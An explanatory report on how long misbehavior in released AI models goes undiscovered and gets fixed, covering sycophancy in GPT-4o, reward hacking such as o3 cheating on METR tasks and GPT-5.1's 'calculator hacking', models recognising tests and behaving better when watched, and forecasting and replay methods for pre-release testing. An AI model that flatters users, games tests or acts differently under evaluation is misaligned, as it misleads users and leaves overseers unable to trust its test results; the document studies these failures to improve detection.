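# How long AI misbehavior goes undiscovered after a model is released, and how fast it is fixed

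## From release to repair: the stages of the loop

Misbehavior in a released AI model is conduct that the developer did not intend or that breaks the developer's own stated rules. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users, or a coding agent may fake a passing test. Developers test their models before release, but some faults are found only in use. Somebody notices the problem, the developer accepts that something is wrong, engineers look for the cause, and the company releases a fix. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published dated accounts of several such episodes. From these we can estimate how long each step takes.

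### The layers of a deployed model

A chatbot consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software. So does a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads, writes and runs software for a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, divides developing such a system into six stages, from gathering data to monitoring after release, though in practice the stages overlap.

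Most of the computing happens during pretraining. The developer collects a vast amount of text, images and other material, filters out duplicates and some of the harmful content, and trains a neural network on the rest. The network is a very large web of connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When it predicts the material wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet work well as an assistant. Faults can begin at this stage, because if the filter misses a recipe for a poison, the finished chatbot may be able to repeat it.

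Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a set of scores called reward signals, and the training algorithm makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users tend to like it.

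The developer has to combine these scores, and the weights can decide which behavior training favors. In an invented example, a user wants an opinion on a poem, and the model writes one frank reply and one flattering one. A signal for quality gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. A signal that predicts thumbs-up clicks gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If only quality counts, training favors the frank reply. If quality has a weight of 0.6 and clicks a weight of 0.4, the frank reply totals 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the model toward flattery, even though quality has the larger weight and nobody asked for flattery. Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main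 reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

Users get the trained model together with a system prompt and a harness. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, on matters such as tone, length and forbidden topics. The operator (the developer itself, or a company that builds on the developer's model) places it before every conversation. The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and settings. Either can go wrong without any change to the model's weights.

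Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three cases of this. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude Code reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and, for most tasks, its final answers to 100. On one of the broader tests that Anthropic ran afterwards, the line lowered two models' performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

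Users have no easy way to tell whether a problem comes from the model or from another layer of the product. They noticed that Claude had become worse at programming, and many blamed the model. The software developer Willison (2026), in a short note that shares Anthropic's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, pointed out that the complaints of the previous two months had been right about the symptoms, but that the models were not at fault.

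A fault can also spread from one layer to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's odd habit of using metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward signal designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. When developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, as OpenAI did, a quirk that began in the reward signal can also enter the training data, and developers then have to remove it from both.

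A release is the moment a model, or a change to it, first reaches users. Releases happen far more often than the launches that make the news. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each combining smaller adjustments that staff had tested separately. Adding a line to the system prompt or changing a default also counts as a release. Developers first release many models internally, where their own staff use them for real work.

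### Four kinds of misbehavior

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. For example, a chatbot might praise a man's courage when he describes his plan to put his pension into lottery tickets.

Reward hacking means getting a high score or passing a test in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a function that adds up invoices might make it always return the one total that the test checks for. The term comes from training, where the score is the reward, but models also do this in ordinary use, where the user's test takes the place of the score.

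An erratic persona is a manner or self-presentation that departs from the character the developer intended. It can be anything from a verbal tic to abuse. For example, a bank's help assistant might start addressing customers as "my loyal subjects". The goblins are a harmless case.

Harmful outputs are responses that could help injure someone or that directly cause injury. For example, a user asks how to clean a bathtub better, and the chatbot recommends mixing two products that produce a poisonous gas when combined.

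These categories overlap. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 counts as sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage. But OpenAI said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could become harmful for some users. Sycophancy also resembles reward hacking, since a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up without helping the user.

### One imaginary fault, from start to finish

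Suppose a company releases an update to its chatbot on March 2. When people describe a symptom, the new version tends to talk them out of seeing a doctor.

On March 5 a nurse posts a screenshot of a bad answer. This is the first sighting of the misbehavior, but it prompts no action. A few similar complaints reach the support desk, mixed in with thousands about other wrong answers. On March 11 a journalist asks the company for comment. Staff try the journalist's questions, repeatedly get the same bad advice, and agree that the model has a fault, which is the recognition stage. The discovery delay, which runs from release until the developer recognises the misbehavior as a fault, is nine days, including the six days after the nurse's post.

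On March 12, before it understands the fault, the company adds a line to the system prompt that tells the model to recommend a doctor whenever a symptom could be serious. This is a stopgap, a quick measure that suppresses a fault without removing its cause. Bad answers become rarer but still appear in long conversations. The company could instead have chosen a rollback, which means returning the February version to service, but that would have removed all the update's improvements along with the flaw.

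Diagnosis takes until March 25, when an engineer comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the training run finds that a reward signal meant to make the chatbot calmer with anxious people gave the highest scores to answers that said "you're probably fine". The diagnosis delay, the time from recognizing the problem to finding its cause, is 14 days. The company can now make a root repair, which is a change to training data, reward signals or code that removes the cause. It drops the signal, retrains the model, tests the result and releases a corrected version on April 20.

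A chain of clinics had built the March version into its booking app and keeps using it until September 30. The clinics write their own system prompt, so the stopgap of March 12 never reached their patients. The last flawed copy therefore goes out of use almost seven months after release. If the company had published the model as open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, copy and run, flawed copies might have stayed in use indefinitely.

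Real cases do not always follow this order. Sometimes staff find the fault and its cause together, and sometimes they never fix the cause because the stopgap seems good enough. But they often act before they understand the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt and then rolled back the model update while it was still working out what had gone wrong.

### Who can notice

Before a model is released, the developer's staff are best placed to notice a fault. OpenAI's experts talk with each new model in sessions they informally call "vibe checks". Some outsiders also have early access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company.

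When staff use a model for real work before its public release, they can reveal problems that artificial tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model showed unwanted behavior, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and later restored access. Automated monitors matter most at this stage, because an agent can take thousands of steps that no person reads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. The company now monitors all staff use in which its frontier models handle tools, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). After public release, AI agents and human reviewers also search usage for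 misuse and for misconduct by the model.

After release, users far outnumber everyone else who might notice a problem. GPT-6.2 came out on a Tuesday in November 2026, and by Wednesday afternoon the technology site Gizmodo had reported its poor early reviews in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release* (Wright, 2026). Those reviews were about quality, which anyone can judge within hours. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances takes more patient observation to find. During the Claude Code troubles, an outside developer, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the agent's tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's later account did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms matched closely.

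Recognition is different because only the developer can do it, so outsiders can correctly report a problem for weeks without effect. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual ones. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems, partly because, according to InfoQ, staff were running different builds from customers.

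Diagnosis also mostly needs staff, since outsiders rarely see training data or reward signals, but outsiders can still help a good deal. Anthropic said that users who sent reports or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults. At OpenAI, a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in a check of verbal tics. OpenAI then found that the word's use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Once a repair is out, it takes the same mixture of users, staff and monitors to find out whether it worked.

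### Why the delay matters

The longer a flawed version stays in service, the more it gets used. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that affected one in 100,000 of them would reach 5,000 people a week. Delay can also carry a fault into the next model. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblin habit, which was mostly amusing, so the new model had it too. If diagnosis takes longer than the time between model generations, a developer may be repairing one model while its successor learns the same fault.

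The delay also matters to a wider dispute about whether people can steer AI by trial and error. Some writers compare AI development to evolution, and others reply that developers, unlike natural selection, can see and correct faults. Whether that reply succeeds depends partly on how soon developers recognise a fault and whether their changes address its actual cause.

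## How the delay is measured, and why the figures mislead

Measuring how long a fault lasted requires a start date and an end date, and a single fault has several possible dates for each. The imaginary medical chatbot has seven relevant dates.

| Event | Date | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2 | 0 |
| First sighting | March 5 | 3 |
| Recognition | March 11 | 9 |
| Stopgap | March 12 | 10 |
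| Cause found | March 25 | 23 |
| Root repair | April 20 | 49 |
| Last use | September 30 | 212 |

The discovery delay was nine days and the diagnosis delay was 14, but the later delays are worth measuring too. After engineers identified the cause, they took 26 more days to fix it, and the clinics kept using the flawed version for 163 days after that.

The date of the first sighting is the least certain of these dates. It is the date of the earliest sighting found so far, so it can become earlier as people search old posts and logs. Other dates may never exist, such as the date the root cause was repaired when a company settles for a stopgap.

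### One fault, several honest answers

The chatbot company could accurately announce that it acted within a day, counting from recognition to the stopgap. A newspaper could just as accurately report that the bad advice went on for ten days, counting from release, and a patient at one of the clinics would also be right to say that it lasted seven months.

Companies that run online services often measure only the time until a temporary fix is in place. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how long engineers at Microsoft took to contain incidents ranging from slow responses to bad answers. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed any code, because engineers on call prefer something quick, such as a rollback. Containing an AI incident took 1.12 time units on average,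 compared with 0.65 for incidents in other cloud services. Readers can't convert those units into hours, because Microsoft's policy kept the real durations out of the paper.

The start date is just as much of a problem. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, distinguishes how long a flaw is in the source code from how long an attacker could exploit it. The second period begins only when developers release a version containing the flaw and ends when users install the patch.

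Some flaws also disappear and return. One bug entered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2015. About a year later, a programmer tidying the code removed it without marking it as a security problem. A new feature brought it back six months after that, and developers fixed it within a month. Its lifetime could be counted as one month or as more than a year and a half. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) count the whole period, because people running older versions may have had the bug throughout.

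It is also hard to say where one AI incident ends and another begins. The Claude Code troubles of spring 2026 can be counted as one incident of 47 days, from the first harmful change to the last repair, or as three incidents, the shortest of which lasted four days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

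An outage is easier to date than misbehavior such as a chatbot flattering its users, because a server that stops answering soon sets off an alarm and flattery doesn't. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service disruptions, gathered 8,189 raw reports and merged the duplicates, including 35 hourly tickets that the Chinese company Moonshot had filed for one outage. It dated each of the remaining 5,868 incidents from the earliest reported start.

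### The faults nobody has found yet

People can at least argue about dates when they have them. A worse error comes from the faults that are missing from the list.

Suppose a new model has 100 faults. People notice 50 of them three days after release and the other 50 after 300 days, so the true average discovery delay is 151.5 days. A researcher who surveys the model 30 days after release finds only the first 50 faults on record and reports an average delay of three days. Her figure is about 50 times too small because it leaves out the faults nobody has found yet.

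This error can also look like progress. If she surveys an older model, released 400 days ago with the same mixture of faults, she gets 151.5 days. She might conclude that the company now catches faults 50 times faster, though nothing has changed. Using a different statistic doesn't necessarily help, since the share of known faults that people noticed within ten days is 100% for the new model and 50% for the old one.

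The same thing happens with real data. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, compared with 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022. Qu warns that this comparison is unfair, since a bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by January 2026. Qu puts more trust in the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. But that share includes only bugs found so far, so it has the same weakness.

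The 0% is suspicious as well. Qu's method relies on a tag that developers add to a fix to identify the change that caused the bug. Probably few developers used the tag around 2010. If so, the quick repairs of those years are missing from the data, leaving only the slow ones.

Sorting by the year of the fix can reverse the trend. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied eleven open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and found that the average age of a security flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Some increase is expected as code ages, because a two-year-old project can't contain a ten-year-old flaw. An analyst could argue that the lifetimes of kernel bugs are getting shorter or longer, depending on whether the bugs are sorted by the year they were introduced or the year they were fixed.

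### How epidemiologists correct for missing cases

Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation, and they faced it early in the COVID-19 pandemic. To estimate the time between infection and symptoms, they could only use data from people who had already fallen ill. When an epidemic is growing fast, most infections are recent, so people who fell ill quickly are over-represented. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an average incubation period of 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. Based on the uncorrected figure, a ten-day quarantine seemed long enough to cover 99% of cases, but after the correction it had to be 14 days.

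The correction accounts for which delays were short enough to be seen. Let f(d) be the share of all delays that last d days, and F(T) the share that last no more than T days. If all the delays started on the same day, then among those found by a survey T days later, the share that lasted d days will be f(d)/F(T), for d up to T. Statisticians look for the curve f that best matches the data after this division.

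For example, suppose a model has 1,000 faults and people find 1% of the remaining faults each day. The true average delay is 100 days. After 30 days, people have found about 260 faults, with an average delay of only 15 days. But discoveries have slowed only slightly, from about 96 in the first ten days to 78 in the last ten. A statistician who assumes that people find a constant share of the remaining faults each day can infer from this that most are still hidden, and can estimate an average delay close to 100 days.

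The method would fail on the researcher's survey, where discoveries stop on day three and the data look complete by day 30. She could learn only from experience with older models that 50 more faults had yet to be discovered. Epidemiologists generally assume that the pattern of delays stays the same during an epidemic. This assumption is riskier for AI, because developers change the model and their own monitoring from one generation to the next, and users find new uses for it.

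Diagnosis and repair are easier to measure than discovery. If the developer has recognised a fault but not yet found its cause, a researcher can still record the delay as, for example, "more than 40 days so far". This is called right censoring, and statisticians have standard methods for it. Charniga and colleagues warn that leaving such cases out brings the truncation problem back. This could easily happen with AI faults, since a company has more to publish once it has found the cause, and may never publish the cases it doesn't solve.

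### What the incident databases contain

Two public databases of AI incidents that could be used to measure these delays both draw on news articles. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse data that a company does not share.

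Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. The database has fields for when the incident happened, when news reports appeared and when someone submitted them, but not for when the system was released or fixed. Official replies from the companies might supply the missing dates, but after the editors began tagging these replies in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

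Even the date of the incident can be unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations went on for years, and no single day stands out.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting, a method from epidemiology, to this database to estimate how many incidents had happened but not yet been reported. If a fifth of incidents are usually reported within a month, ten reports in the first month suggest about 50 incidents in total.

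For self-driving cars, reports lagged behind events by an average of 170 days. Some very late reports must have pulled that average up, because the curve fitted to the data implies a median of only about 17 days. For deepfakes after 2021, the median lag was one day. These lags run from the event to the report, so they leave out the time a fault existed before it did any harm and the time it took to repair.

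They also compared the database with a better source, California's collision reports, which companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads must file within ten days of every collision. Between 2019 and early 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never gained more than four self-driving incidents in a month. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match), and shifting one of them by up to six months made little difference. The main problem was therefore that most collisions never reached the database, rather than that they reached it late. A correction for delay can't be used to estimate when the missing ones would have appeared.

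New laws should produce more reports, but the reports won't measure how long faults go unnoticed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies two, ten or 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and California's SB 53 usually gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Both laws count from the day the company learns of the incident, so a company can take a year to notice a fault without missing a deadline.

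### Two yardsticks: software flaws and harmful drugs

Researchers in other fields, such as software security, have been measuring these delays for much longer. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that 5,914 security flaws in their eleven projects stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or just over four years, with a median of 1,078 days. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. Writing a patch is usually much quicker, and *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives a median of 34 days. Flaws therefore seem to go undiscovered for most of the time they are in the code.

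AI may soon make these figures out of date. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models are used to find security flaws, counts 10,326 distinct finders credited in 2026, up from 3,987 in 2025, and cites reports that flaws are now found faster than they can be fixed. Better searching could temporarily raise the measured average lifetime of flaws, because it would turn up very old ones that earlier searches had missed.

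Medicine has better records of what happens after the first complaint. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the median time from the first published report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For a quarter of the drugs, it was 15 years or more. The median time from launch was eight years to that first report and 18 years to withdrawal (medians, unlike averages, need not add up).

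Drugs launched after 1960 were withdrawn sooner, with a median of three years from report to withdrawal and ten from launch. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that better reporting of side effects explains much of the shorter time from launch to withdrawal. That is plausible, but truncation may again account for some of the improvement. The last withdrawals in their study date from 2013, so it could include a drug launched in 2000 only if the drug was withdrawn within 13 years. The first withdrawal also rarely ended a drug's use, since only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

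These comparisons suit some AI faults better than others. A program with a security flaw can work normally until somebody attacks it, and doctors can mistake a drug's side effect for an ordinary illness. An AI fault that appears only after a rare request can be similarly hard to notice. But a chatbot that flatters everyone shows its fault in the first conversation, so four years would be far too lenient a standard for it.

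Days are also a crude unit, because a rare fault has far more chances to appear each day in a popular product than in one with few users. Counting the conversations before discovery would be fairer, if developers published the numbers.

### When a model keeps learning

All these measurements require a release date, which most current models have. Developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, and it learns nothing from its conversations until they train another version. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is looking up a saved note, and its weights haven't changed.

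The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed during use, which researchers call continual learning. As of January 2026, frontier models did not yet do this at scale. The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses to help with something that looks like hacking, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to comply when users object.

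Suppose the company released this assistant in January, the assistant first helped a criminal on June 10, and staff noticed the next day. Counting from release gives a delay of about five months, but the model didn't have the fault in January. Counting from June 10 gives a delay of one day, but the assistant had been growing more compliant for months and might have helped a criminal in May if one had asked. There may be no single day when a reasonable willingness to help became misbehavior.

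If the company had saved a copy of the model every day, engineers could narrow the range of possible dates by giving each copy the criminal's request and finding the first one that agreed to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in use, and testing it again whenever it differs too much from the version that evaluators examined. Each new test would at least show whether the fault was present on that date, and the fault must have begun between the last test the model passed and the first one it failed.

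## What testing before release finds and what it leaves

Developers test a model on thousands of prompts before they release it, and the tests catch some faults. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, was caught cheating on METR's tasks. But a test can miss a fault if it is rare, if the prompts differ from real use, if nobody is looking for it, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better.

### What a clean result can rule out

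Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer runs n test conversations that resemble real use. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a fault appears once in 1,000 conversations, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests and a 95% chance in 3,000.

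A model that passes n tests without a failure may still have a failure rate, p, above zero. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would give n clean tests a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

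If a model passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving, the upper limit on its misbehavior rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day could still misbehave 30,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Most test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of prompts, compared with the billions that released models handle every day.

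A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, it happens about 100 times on the first day. If users report one case in 1,000, the developer waits an average of ten days for the first report. Half the time it comes within a week, and one time in 20 it takes more than a month. If the developer ignores the reports until it has ten, the average wait is 100 days.

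On a product with a million conversations a day, the same fault would happen once a day, and the first report would come after almost three years on average. On both products the fault happens about 1,000 times before anyone reports it, so finding it sooner on the larger product doesn't mean fewer people were affected.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from each test prompt. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the 500th try. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer. Even prompts that rarely do so provide information about the failures to expect from a larger set of prompts.

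Researchers found that the most dangerous prompt in a set becomes more dangerous in a predictable way as the set grows. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts causes misbehavior one time in 10^4, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so one time in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then cause misbehavior about one time in 50, which is 20 times as often as any prompt in the 1,000-prompt test. The actual method fits this curve to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

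To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small samples of these prompts to predict the worst prompt in much larger samples. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and four Claude models, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

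The method also worked for some misbehavior that no user had asked for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts, such as one for a medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

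An error of a factor of ten could also turn the ten-day wait for a first report into one day or 100. The forecasts in the experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The developer must also know which behavior to measure.

### Unrealistic prompts and unexpected faults

Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the usual tests at AI companies as a mix of hand-written prompts, artificial scenarios, and real messages picked for being severe or adversarial. These tests help show how a model behaves under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

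OpenAI has a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, made from real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked at 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one GPT-5 model to the next. The tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in seven of the 13, about as many as guessing would.

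Even a realistic prompt reveals a fault only if someone checks the answer for it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. GPT-5.1 later developed a habit of using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and none of the categories it was tracking at the time covered it. Other faults appear only in long tasks, as OpenAI learned when its staff used a model built for such tasks.

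### Models that recognise a test

When asked, models can usually tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labeled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The format often made a test recognizable, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file called solution.py.

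A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while taking one, so the researchers also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. In tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against the people it serves, it wrote that it was in a test 27% of the time. It did so 1.2% of the time in tests for reward hacking and 0.018% of the time in real use. It reasoned much more often about how overseers would check or score its work, doing so 62% of the time in the scheming tests, 76% in the reward hacking tests and 0.12% in real use.

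This awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being in a test. The share of answers that mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the method, while misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Altering the model may itself have caused some of that rise, but if the loss of awareness caused any of it, the original 0% understated how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

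Awareness of tests can also grow during training. A talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in a single run of reinforcement learning. In January 2026 Apollo Research tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo cited the model's strong awareness of tests as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

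More recent figures are harder to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect tests less often, or it may detect them just as often but mention it less. Its test results would be more trustworthy only in the first case.

### Replaying real conversations

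Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by building them from real, recent ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, picked a user's message at random from each conversation and deleted everything after it. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. For example, if somebody had asked GPT-5.2 to explain a tax form, GPT-5.4 would answer the same message, with the same conversation before it.

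An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and other models counted the familiar kinds. After release, OpenAI repeated the counts on real use to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

The replayed conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the Challenging Prompts did no better than chance. Replaying conversations also removed most of the clues that a model was being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

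The results were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave the better estimate in 11 of 20 categories and were no better overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays gave the better estimate in eight. Developers most need a warning in those categories, because the previous model's rate doesn't reveal the change.

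The replays also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they say they have since fixed.

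Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

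They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all the help. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) included forecasts of misbehavior based on simulated Codex sessions.

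Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can apply the method to public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use chatbots differently than they did then.

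Replaying old conversations can still miss very rare failures. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only after a model gains new abilities. If a new model were the first that could manage a user's bank account, no earlier conversation would show how it handles an overdraft.

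### Automated audits

The audit has to recognise misbehavior that nobody has described yet, which is harder than using models to count known faults. The only evidence that it can do so is calculator hacking, which it found when the researchers ran it on replayed conversations for GPT-5.1. This means that OpenAI could have discovered the behavior before release. But the researchers ran the test after the fact, and the behavior was fairly common. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period, so the study can't show how many subtler faults the audit would miss.

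The models that count cases of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, also read the tested model's reasoning, which often reveals what it was trying to do. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. On WildChat, hiding it increased the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers warn that future models may reason less openly, which would make this kind of misbehavior harder for developers to detect too.

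In another automated approach, one model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when it made more than a hundredfold difference. They caution that deliberately searching for bad behavior can find prompts so contrived that no user would write them, and can miss real faults by searching in the wrong place.

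### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

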